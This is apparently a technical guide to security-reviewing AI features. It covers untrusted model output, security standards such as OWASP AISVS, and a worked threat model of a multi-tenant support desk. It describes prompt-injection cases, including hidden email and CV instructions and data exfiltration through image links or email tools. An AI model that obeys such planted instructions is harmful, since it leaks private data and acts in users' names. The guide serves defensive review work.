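# Security review of AI features: checking displayed output, generated database queries and plugin calls

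## Why a model's output counts as untrusted input

An AI feature in a software product sends text to a large language model, a program that generates text, and then uses the reply. It may display the reply in a browser, run it against a database or pass it to another program. Before release, a company will usually want a security review, in which engineers work out how someone could misuse the feature and decide what to do about each possibility. Most of that work is threat modelling, which the *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, organises the exercise around five questions: what the system is, whom it may affect, what can go wrong, how the design responds, and whether the analysis is good enough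 for the current stage. A response can eliminate, reduce, transfer or accept a threat.

A baseline checklist is the minimum set of checks that every feature must pass before release. It saves a team from rediscovering known faults, and it gives small features some scrutiny when nobody has a week to spend on them. OWASP is a non-profit whose lists of web security risks many teams use as a starting point. A typical item in version 4 of its verification standard was to confirm that the documentation covers and justifies all of the application's trust boundaries, components and significant data flows. The standard required this only at the upper two of its three levels. An AI feature probably needs it at every level, since a reviewer cannot check trust boundaries that are not documented.

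### Trust boundaries and sinks in an ordinary web form

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted source to a component that acts on it, so the software must check the data there. For example, a shop's programmers write its order page, but anyone on the internet can type anything into the field for the customer's name. The component that receives the data is called a sink if it interprets the data, as a browser, a database engine or an API (an interface through which one program calls another) does.

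The customer's name reaches two sinks, or components that receive and use it. The first is the database, where the shop's server stores the name by sending a command in SQL, the standard query language. If the programmer pasted the name directly into the command, a customer could type SQL into the name field and the database would run it, which is called SQL injection. The second is the browser in which a clerk later opens the order. If the customer typed a script as the name and the page includes it unchanged, the script runs with the clerk's access, which is called cross-site scripting. On a printed parcel label, the same text would only look odd. Reviewers trace data to its sinks because the danger of a piece of text depends on the component that receives it.

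Both faults have dependable fixes. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately, so the database interprets the command before it processes the name. For the browser, the server replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with codes that the browser displays as text.

Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modelling, found that some learners got stuck on the word "trust" in "trust boundary", and has shortened the term to "boundary" in the new edition. *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that people use "boundary" to mean the place, the policy that should hold there and the technical system that enforces the policy. A reviewer needs all three, but a dashed line on a diagram shows only the place.

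### How a context comes together

Suppose the shop adds an assistant that answers the clerk's questions about customer emails. The model behind it processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next one. It bases each prediction on its context, which is all the text it receives for one answer. The application typically puts the company's own instructions first, then the conversation so far and the clerk's question. It may also search for relevant documents and add those. If the model calls a plugin, which is any outside tool it can use, the result also goes into the context and the model continues its answer. By the time the clerk reads the answer, the context may contain text written by the company, the clerk and any customer who sent an email.

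*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's context as a single continuous stream of tokens, with tags that mark each stretch as system instructions, user message, tool result and so on. Developers train models to give system instructions more authority than user messages, and to treat tool results as information, not instructions. Prompt injection is an attempt to get around this ranking. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the company's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and doesn't need to use the product.

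Ye and colleagues found that the tags affect the model less than their designers intended. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which tag was present. They then applied the classifiers to real user messages wrapped in the tag for tool results. In four models of moderate size, the classifiers still put the probability that this was user text at 76 to 88% on average, so the way the text sounded had outweighed its label. A second experiment made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a secret file while it summarised a web page. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the hidden command registered least as user text, and 70% when it registered most. The largest commercial models might do better, as the tests covered only models with accessible internals and up to 120 billion parameters.

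Developers can mark outside text with delimiters, labels and warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends these measures as useful engineering but concludes that they "do not create a hard security boundary".

### The least trusted text sets the level

Any passage in the context can influence any part of the answer, and the answer doesn't reliably show which passages did. A reviewer therefore cannot attribute one sentence of the output to the company and another to the customer. The safe assumption is that the whole output is no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the context, which for the shop's assistant is an email from a stranger.

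A model's output is untrusted even when everyone inside the company behaves well. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attacker sent an email that read like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but further down it stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance" system. The user then asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a new employee process. In testing, the attack worked half the time, even though the user was honest and both the model and the product were OpenAI's.

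The developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The least trusted writer therefore limits what the model should be able to do. A shop that would not let a stranger issue refunds should not give a refund tool to a model that is reading the stranger's email. The trust level depends on what is in the model's context, so an assistant needs tighter limits once it has opened the inbox, even if the model and the clerk using it have not changed.

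### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison and Bista's rule reached many security teams through a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might turn out to be the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In the December post, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, called that comparison dangerous.

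David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection. In both, text that should be data ends up working as an instruction. David C's example is a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. SQL injection can be fixed because a database engine processes commands and values separately. A parameterised query uses that separation, so no value can become a command, however it is worded. A model only predicts the next token, so a developer can't pass it the CV with a guarantee that nothing in it will work as an instruction. Training the model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data, adds a separation between the two on top of a technology that lacks one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

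David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate access rights and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage, mainly through deterministic controls, which are rules in ordinary code that give the same result whatever the model writes. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

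None of this proves that separation is impossible, and models have since become much more resistant to attack. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for the previous model. These are large gains, but they don't provide the same kind of assurance as a parameterised query. Zero successes in 129 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and attackers choose their attempts deliberately and can keep trying. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on a system that operates a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%, according to VentureBeat. In a constrained coding environment,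 the same model resisted all 200 attempts, so the risk depends heavily on where the model is used. A low attack success rate is a good reason to choose one model over another, but a weak reason to skip the check at the sink.

Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not remove the need to check a model's output where it is used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt what a model passes to a tool even if the model obeys no outside instruction. For example, an invoice with a false account number contains no command, but a model that copies the number into a payment has done what the attacker wanted.

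### Is this only input validation under a new name?

Web developers have treated outside text as hostile for decades, so many will wonder what is new about untrusted model output. Several sources support their doubt. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes in *CWE-1426*, its entry on unvalidated AI output, that many reported prompt injection flaws look like typical injection attacks, except that the hostile text comes from the model. It compares them to "second-order" SQL injection, where the text sits in a database until a later query uses it. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matched OWASP's ten main risks for language models to MITRE's catalogue and found entries for all but misinformation. In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, including the NCSC,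 advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems.

The objection is right about the sinks. Browsers and databases have the same weaknesses they always had, and the model usually adds no new ones. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*. Many of the existing fixes still apply too, including encoding text before display and checking the user's rights on every API call.

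Applications can no longer rely on checking input alone. A filter for SQL injection looks for SQL, but an attack on a model can be written in ordinary English. OpenAI reports that products that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting one amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Blocking a list of phrases is no more reliable, because an attacker can reword the request.

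The text can also arrive in a third party's document, without passing through the company's own form. Second-order SQL injection works similarly, but here the text can arrive in far more ways, because anything the model can read can carry it. The third party doesn't have to be a criminal. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending visiting AI agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, a practice it had adopted to counter abuse, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

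For a reviewer, the most important change is that the dangerous text may not exist yet when the input filter runs. In one attack on DeepSeek's chat page, the hostile markup arrived in encoded form and the model decoded it, so an input filter looking for markup would have found none. MITRE lists a similar failure, in which an interface for ChatGPT validated its input but not the model's output, which allowed cross-site scripting. The usual checks on untrusted input still apply, but they have to run between the model and the sink.

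In a typical product, model output crosses three boundaries. If a browser displays the output, markup in it can run a script in the user's session or send private data to an attacker without a click. If a database runs a query the model wrote, the query can read or change records the user isn't allowed to access. If the output goes to a plugin, text from a third party can trigger an action in the user's name, such as a payment or an email.

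## What published standards require

Security teams have no single agreed procedure for reviewing displayed output, generated queries and plugin calls, but several organisations publish lists and standards that cover parts of the job. The best starting point is OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) 1.0, because it is written for AI systems and its requirements are testable. A team will also need OWASP's general web standard, ASVS 5.0, for the ordinary browser and database code around the model. The lowest level of AISVS probably leaves out some checks that matter for all three kinds of output, so a team should go beyond that level.

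### Risk lists, verification standards, management standards and certifications

A risk list describes the most serious things that can go wrong. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. The developers of the shop's email assistant could learn from it that unchecked model output can run a script in the clerk's browser, but it wouldn't help them much in deciding whether their own page has that fault.

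OWASP describes AISVS, its verification standard, as a catalogue in which every requirement should be "verifiable, testable, and implementable". For the shop's page, a reviewer would trace the model's answer to the browser, check that the page encodes it, and record a pass or fail.

Management standards, chiefly ISO/IEC 42001, cover how an organisation runs its AI work, including who is responsible for it and how managers review the risks. A company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still ship the faulty page, because the standard covers the company's processes rather than the code of any one feature. Beard similarly argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that a board can approve an AI policy, but security chiefs still need evidence that someone has tested the agent's permissions and the data flows. Beard works for LRQA, an assurance firm that sells such testing, but the point still holds.

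In a certification, an outside assessor checks evidence against published requirements and issues a certificate. This is useful to a customer who can't inspect the product. But the certificate covers only what the scheme requires, and some schemes accept evidence as limited as a screenshot.

OWASP deliberately leaves governance to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and guides to the EU AI Act rather than covering it in AISVS. AISVS also doesn't define a method for assessing risk. A company may well need several kinds of document, but the engineers who carry out the review mostly need AISVS.

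### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026

OWASP published the current edition of its risk list in early August 2026. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement. For this one, OWASP (2026) says it tested that judgement against thousands of real incidents. According to the security firm Citadelo, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. The ranking gives 25% of the weight to incident data and 75% to a community vote.

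| 2026 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text in the context changes what the model does | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches someone who should not have it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, rights or independence than its task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 |
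| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shapes the model's answers | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or programs rely on false output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The model reveals instructions meant to stay hidden | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The index that retrieves documents has faults | 8 |
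| 10 | Improper output handling | Software passes model output to a sink without checking it | 5 |

A risk's number is ambiguous without the edition, because the numbering changes between editions. RAND, a research institute, published a set of baseline controls that uses "LLM06" for sensitive information disclosure, but LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. Teams can also use an outdated edition by accident. Eric (2026) reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese developer site, that on 12 August OWASP's landing page for the list still showed the 2025 risks and said there was nothing newer, although the 2026 edition was already on another page of the same site.

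### The fall of improper output handling

Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth in OWASP's new ranking, although it covers two of the three boundaries in this review almost by definition. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the previous edition, illustrates the risk with a web page that runs a script the model produced, a chat feature whose generated query deletes every table in a database, and a website summariser that sends private data to an attacker's server. A manager who reads the new ranking could reasonably ask whether these checks are still worth the time.

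The combined vote and incident data moved improper output handling down five places, below every risk that used to rank beneath it. Three of those risks, excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation, moved up the list. The other two, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses, each dropped a place but still finished above output handling, so the rise of other risks only partly explains its fall.

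That result is weaker evidence of how often output faults occur than it seems, because opinion makes up three quarters of the weight and sometimes conflicts with the incident data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP noted that misinformation was among the top threats by number of incidents, yet it ranks only seventh. Prompt injection ranks first with comparatively few incidents.

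The way incidents are classified may also hide output faults. For example, an email could contain hidden instructions that make the shop's assistant write an image link with a customer's address inside it. When the clerk's browser loads the image, it sends the address to the attacker. An analyst could file this under prompt injection because of its cause, or under sensitive information disclosure because of its harm, although an output check would have stopped it. If analysts usually classify by cause or harm, output handling faults will look rarer than they are.

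Public vulnerability databases mostly record faults in products that outsiders use and study. Generated database queries often run in internal tools, such as reporting assistants, and a company that finds a bad query there will normally fix it without telling anyone. Incidents involving generated queries are therefore probably under-represented in these databases.

The number of incidents may also be low partly because many web frameworks encode text by default, which would have prevented some of them. If so, a low count would be a bad reason to remove that encoding.

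The list better supports spending more time on plugins. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told OWASP that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on the risk of excessive agency. His company sponsors the project and sells protection for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Still, a team with one spare day would do well to spend it reviewing what the model is permitted to do. The output checks should stay in the baseline, because they take little work and a missing check does the same damage however other companies rank the risk.

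There is also little sign that developers have fully addressed these risks. Microsoft compared its own toolkit for controlling AI agents with the ten risks in the edition before the 2025 one, and found that the toolkit had some way to detect nine of them. For six of the ten, though, the detection code was a separate utility that the toolkit didn't automatically run as part of enforcement. The widest gaps were in sanitising output and protecting sensitive data.

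### AISVS 1.0 and its three levels

AISVS 1.0 has 12 chapters and 191 requirements. Chapter 7 covers model output, chapter 9 covers agents and the software that coordinates them, and chapter 10 covers MCP, the widely used standard for connecting models to plugins. Other chapters cover training data, infrastructure and model supply chains. A team that rents its model can test little in these areas itself and will have to ask the provider for evidence.

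OWASP assigns each requirement a level. It intends Level 1 as the essential baseline for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing features and anything that processes personal data, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends that most production systems aim for at least Level 2.

*Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, a partly Japanese copy of a draft of chapter 7, sets its central rule at Level 1, which is that components that process model output must treat it as untrusted input, for example by using parameterised queries. Level 1 also requires the application to check all output against a strict schema, which defines the fields the output may have and the type of each. The model must not send emails, write files or run code without the user's explicit confirmation, which is also a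 Level 1 requirement.

The schema requirement gives a chat feature limited protection. A schema mostly constrains the shape of the output, so an answer can have the right fields and still contain a hostile link in one of them. The requirement helps much more when the model is supposed to return a number or choose from a short list.

At Level 2, the draft requires an application to "prevent model-generated output from triggering automatic outbound requests" to places an attacker controls. Automatic requests are those that software makes without a click, for instance to load an image. The draft suggests turning off automatic loading of outside content or allowing it only from approved addresses. If the released version kept this requirement at Level 2, a team that verifies only Level 1 will not check for one of the simplest ways of getting private data out of an assistant.

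The draft's division between levels is odd, because Level 1 requires scanning every response for hate speech and estimating how confident the model is in each answer. Those measures may be sensible, but neither would stop the clerk's browser from sending a customer's address to a stranger.

Chapter 10 has a similar split. In its draft text, Level 1 requires that a production system connect only to MCP servers on an approved list, that clients present a valid access token with every request, and that software validate a plugin's response before adding it to the model's context. An access token is a credential that shows what its holder may do, but a valid token doesn't prove that the user may perform a particular action. Level 2 requirements address this. One requires MCP servers to "enforce access control on every tool invocation", which includes checking that the user's token covers both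 the tool and the specific values passed to it. Another requires that servers "do not pass through access tokens received from clients to downstream APIs", because a forwarded token can let one service act with rights that the user granted to another.

Level 2 in the draft also requires that the model see only the tools the current user may use and that, if a plugin's description of a tool changes, someone approve the tool again before the model can call it.

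Beard's account of the released standard confirms that chapter 10 covers token validation on each request, authorisation for individual tools and the screening of plugin responses for indirect prompt injection. According to Beard, chapter 9 adds human approval for high-impact actions, limits on how long an agent can run, and a way to shut it down. The requirements' levels and numbers are less certain, because OWASP moved requirements around while drafting. For example, the requirement on access control for each call went from 10.2.7 to 10.2.4 in a single edit. Anyone copying a number or level into a contract or policy should first check it in version 1.0.

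A workable baseline for an AI feature is therefore Level 1 of chapters 7, 9 and 10, plus the requirements on automatic requests, access control for each call and token forwarding, whatever their level. This changes nothing for customer-facing products, for which OWASP already recommends Level 2, but it matters for internal tools. A busy team might assign the shop's assistant to Level 1 because it is for the shop's own clerks, even though it reads emails from strangers and handles customers' personal data.

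OWASP also maintains a research wiki that describes, for every requirement, which attacks it defends against, what evidence a reviewer should collect and how mature the available tools are. This is probably the most useful part for a team doing its first review. Because version 1.01 is in progress, OWASP recommends citing requirements with their version number, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, which is about changing the credentials of AI agents on a schedule.

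### ASVS 5.0 for the code around the model

The Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is OWASP's older standard for web applications, and AISVS copies its structure. OWASP created it so that firms offering the same web security test would be about equally thorough. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, version 5.0 came out in May 2025 with 17 chapters and three levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

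ASVS 5.0 deliberately omits AI requirements. SoftwareMill, a software company that reviewed the new version, quotes the standard's creators as saying that AI is "worth a separate standard". The ASVS requirements on encoding text before display still apply unchanged to model output.

They apply less well to databases. A parameterised query protects only a command that a programmer wrote in advance. When a model writes the query, the command itself is untrusted, and a reviewer could confirm that every value is a parameter even though the query reads another customer's orders. Meeting that ASVS requirement is useful, but it doesn't show that a generated query is safe.

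### Plugin lists and certification schemes

OWASP has a separate Top 10 for MCP, whose entries include mishandled tokens and servers that connect without approval. In June 2026, OWASP's project page listed it in its third phase, a beta release with pilot testing, so it was less mature than the other OWASP documents. A team can use it to identify what might go wrong with a plugin, but AISVS chapter 10 is the better source of tests.

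OWASP also has an earlier verification standard for language models, LLMSVS. Snyk, a security company that helped write it, contributed an MCP section with 17 testable requirements, including a list of approved servers and a check that each server's description has not changed. These requirements overlap heavily with AISVS, so a new team has little reason to work from both.

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents, and its control C006 deals with faults in output. In the copy on myctrl.tools, a core measure is that the product labels content by trustworthiness and applies different controls depending on its source. Typical evidence is a screenshot or code showing, for instance, a badge on third-party content or stricter sanitisation for external sources. Detecting hostile patterns in the output is a supplemental measure.

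This approach works for a document that the product displays unchanged, but less well for a model's answer, because nobody can reliably trace the answer's parts to their sources. The badge also would not stop a browser from loading an image. A buyer who sees an AIUC-1 certificate should ask what evidence the vendor submitted for C006, because a strict sanitiser gives much more protection than a badge.

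HITRUST, whose certifications are common in American healthcare, has drafted AI security requirements that call for the system to apply output encoding to text from a model. The assessor has to examine evidence that it does. One suggested measurement is the percentage of model output that the system encodes. If a browser displays the output, any figure below 100% should concern a reviewer.

### Control catalogues from NIST, ETSI and industry groups

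Large organisations often choose a system's security measures from a list called a control catalogue, such as NIST's SP 800-53. In 2025 NIST began a project to write control overlays for AI systems. Each overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53 for one kind of use, such as a generative AI assistant or a single agent. The overlays will be most useful to organisations that must already follow SP 800-53. NIST planned to issue them one at a time, so a team may need to check whether the one for its kind of feature is final.

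Cyber Compliance Watch, a site that tracks such publications, lists two more baselines. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards institute, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The "EN" marks it as a full European Standard, which may give it weight with European customers and public buyers. NIST IR 8596 applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

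Industry groups have their own catalogues. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a control in development that comes close to naming all three boundaries. It requires software to validate model output for format, malicious patterns and sensitive data before passing it to "users, application or plugins", and to redact, encode or reject whatever fails. The control applies at every level of data sensitivity, including public data. A check for "malicious patterns" can miss a generated query that reads the wrong customer's records, because such a query can look normal. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers 18 areas of control for companies that build products on someone else's model.

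No team can review a feature against all of these. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published in September 2026, reduces the work by linking 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. A team can take its tests from AISVS and use the crosswalk when a customer or auditor asks about a different framework. A link means that two documents address the same problem, but passing a test from one may not satisfy the other.

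### Coverage of the three boundaries

In the table below, a specific test is a requirement that two competent reviewers would probably check in the same way. A general principle identifies the right problem, but the reviewer has to work out how to test for it.

| Document | Status in 2026 | Displayed output | Generated queries | Plugin calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 2026 | Published in August | General principle | General principle | General principle |
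| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Stable release | Specific test | General principle in chapter 7 | Specific test |
| OWASP ASVS 5.0 | Released in May 2025 | Specific test, written for all web output | General principle | General principle |
| OWASP MCP Top 10 | Beta in June | Nothing | General principle, if the database is behind an MCP server | General principle |
| AIUC-1, control C006 | In use as a certification scheme | General principle | General principle | General principle |
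| HITRUST output encoding requirement | Draft | Specific test | Nothing | Nothing |
| FINOS output control | In development | General principle | General principle | General principle |

Displayed output has the most specific tests. Plugin calls depend heavily on AISVS, and on requirements that were at Level 2 in the draft.

Published standards cover generated database queries less well than displayed output or plugin calls. The AISVS rule on untrusted output covers parameterised queries, but not which records a model-written query may read. A reviewer should therefore apply AISVS chapter 5, on access control and identity, to the database account that runs the query. Government guidance doesn't go much further. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man includes an internal tool with a generated query among its examples of unsafe output handling, but the fault it describes is again a lack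 of parameterisation and validation. A team whose feature generates queries should expect to write some of its own tests.

### Evidence of adoption

OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 edition of its risk list in the first 48 hours, and its generative AI project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Other organisations structure their own work around OWASP's lists, as RAND did with its baseline controls. Microsoft has also compared its toolkit with the MCP Top 10, which is still in beta, and reports that the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten risks. Because Microsoft assessed its own product, the comparison is better evidence that the list is in use than that the toolkit is secure.

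There is much less evidence for AISVS. In *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026), the security consultancy Blueinfy says it sends clients questionnaires based on the standard before or during development. It reports better discussions, fewer redesigns and less repair work afterwards, but gives no figures. The standard's GitHub page had 437 stars, a rough sign of developer interest and a modest number for such an ambitious standard.

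Downloads and questionnaires show that people have read these documents, but they don't show that products pass the tests. A vendor that claims to "follow OWASP" may only have read the Top 10. OWASP suggests citing individual AISVS requirements when buying AI products. A buyer who does this can ask for the version, the level and the result of each test, and will learn far more than from a general claim.

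## Mapping an AI feature before the review

AISVS gives a team tests, but the team still has to find every place in its own product where they apply. Reviewers easily overlook a boundary that users rarely see, such as a nightly email containing the assistant's summaries. A map of the feature makes that less likely. A team can draw one in five steps:

1. List every source of text that can enter the model's context, and who can write to it.
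2. List every sink that the output reaches, including exports, notifications, emails and logs.
3. Record whose identity each sink uses, and whose data that identity can reach.
4. Join the sources to the sinks, and mark the paths that an outsider can influence.
5. Decide how deeply to review each path.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends much the same approach of tracing the path from untrusted text to a serious effect and then finding the independent control that limits it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises teams to assess the risk while designing the interface, prompts and architecture. A risky connection is easy to remove at that stage, but after release customers may depend on it.

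### A support desk shared by many companies

Suppose a vendor sells support-desk software to many companies, called tenants, whose tickets are all stored in one PostgreSQL database. Anyone can open a ticket by emailing a tenant. An assistant summarises the ticket for the tenant's staff in Markdown, a simple notation that a web page can turn into headings, links and images. The assistant also has plugins for email, calendar and customer records.

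A separate question box answers questions such as how many refund requests arrived last month. A model writes the SQL, the database runs it, and the model reads the results. It then answers in words or writes another query if it needs more data.

### Steps 1 and 2: listing sources and sinks

The support desk has seven sources: the developers' instructions, the staff member's question, the ticket with its attachments, messages in the staff member's mailbox, calendar entries, customer records and query results. For each one, the reviewer should ask who can write to it, which is often a larger group than the people who can read it. Strangers can usually send invitations to a staff calendar, even though it looks internal. Customers type their own names into the sign-up form that creates their records. The query results come from the product's own database, which is full of tickets written by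 strangers. Outsiders can write to every source except the developers' instructions and the staff member's question.

The sinks are harder to list because some of them work out of sight. The support desk has eight:

| Sink | What happens without anyone's approval | Whose rights it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The page renders Markdown and loads images | The staff member's session |
| Database | The database runs the query | The product's own account, which can read and change every tenant's rows |
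| Email plugin | The plugin searches the mailbox and sends messages | The staff member's mailbox |
| Calendar plugin | The plugin creates events and invites guests | The staff member's calendar |
| Customer-records plugin | The plugin reads and updates records | One account shared by all tenants |
| Notification email | Staff receive the summary as plain text | The product's mail server |
| Export | The product saves an answer as a spreadsheet of plain text cells | The staff member's session |
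| Log | The product stores the context and output, and shows them as plain text | The vendor's engineers, who can read every tenant's entries |

Notifications are worth listing even when they seem minor. Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files through images in emails to the user's own inbox. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, gives external communication and data logging their own trust boundaries.

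Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, show that blocking one sink can achieve little if another, just as easy to use, is overlooked. They modelled a developer who runs a booking service and lets OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, answer customer emails and query the live database. In their scenario, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out. The team scored this risk at 9, the top of its scale. Running the agent's commands in a container without network access left the score at 9, because data could still leave through the email tool, which ran outside the container, or through the developer's chat app, which loaded images automatically. The score fell to 3 only with both a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for links that carried data. These scores are expert judgements about a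 modelled system, not measured attack rates.

A diagram helps with both lists. W3C suggests drawing the data flow first, then adding the trust boundaries. If the diagram shows no boundaries, the team should ask whether every part of the system has the same privileges.

### Step 3: recording identities and tenants

Who counts as an outsider often depends on the right-hand column of the table. A staff member is an insider at their own company but an outsider to every other company on the support desk. This makes no difference when the email plugin uses the staff member's own mailbox, but it matters a great deal for the database and the customer-records plugin, because their accounts can reach every tenant. At those two sinks, and in the shared log, the reviewer should treat a staff member's question as text from an outsider.

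*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a fault of this kind on a test system for AP2, Google's protocol for payments by AI agents. A payments platform kept approvals for all its merchants in one data store and did not record which merchant each approval belonged to. Without tricking a model or forging a signature, one merchant could submit a transaction reference through its own legitimate connection and receive a payment credential belonging to a rival's customer.

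A team can miss this fault because of where it draws its boundaries. In the healthcare study, the analysts treated flows that crossed a boundary as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. A reviewer who made the same assumption and drew a single boundary around the support desk's database would miss every path from one tenant to another.

### Step 4: joining sources to sinks

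A source has a path to a sink if text from the source can be in the context when the model writes output for the sink. Every source in a context therefore connects to every sink that the output reaches. In the table below, "out" marks a path that an outsider can influence, "in" marks a path that only insiders can influence, and a dash means no path.

| Source | Browser | Database | Email | Calendar | Records | Notification | Export | Log |
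|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' instructions | in | in | in | in | in | in | in | in |
| Staff question | in | out | in | in | out | in | in | out |
| Ticket | out | – | out | out | out | out | – | out |
| Mailbox | out | – | out | out | out | out | – | out |
| Calendar entries | out | – | out | out | out | out | – | out |
| Customer records | out | – | out | out | out | out | – | out |
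| Query results | out | out | – | – | – | – | out | out |

Seven sources and eight sinks make 56 possible pairs. Of these, 44 are real paths, and an outsider can influence 31 of them. The other 12 cells are empty because the assistant and the question box have separate contexts. If the vendor merged them into one assistant, it would create all 12 paths.

Reviewers can easily miss the path from query results back to the database. The first query depends only on the developers' instructions and the staff member's question. But the model reads the results before it writes a follow-up query, so a stranger's ticket can influence the next query the database runs.

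### Step 5: setting the depth of review

A basic review confirms a simple fact, such as that the notification is plain text. A deep review examines the control at the sink and tests it with hostile input. Two well-known rules of thumb help decide which review a path needs.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make the model fetch the private data and send it out. The data can leave through an image that the page loads or a link that the user clicks. The support desk's assistant has all three features because it can look up customer records, reads strangers' tickets and writes Markdown that can load images.

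Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. Meta labels three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties. If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. A session is one context, so starting again with an empty context resets the count. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

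The two rules give different results in the four cases below. In the last two, the model has not yet read any outsider's text.

| Case | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket makes the assistant put a customer's address in an image link | Caught | Caught |
| A ticket makes the assistant overwrite a customer's record | Missed, because nothing leaks | Caught |
| A manager asks to close old unanswered tickets, and the query closes all old tickets | Missed | Missed |
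| A staff member's question returns another company's tickets | Missed | Missed, if the reviewer treats the staff member as trusted |

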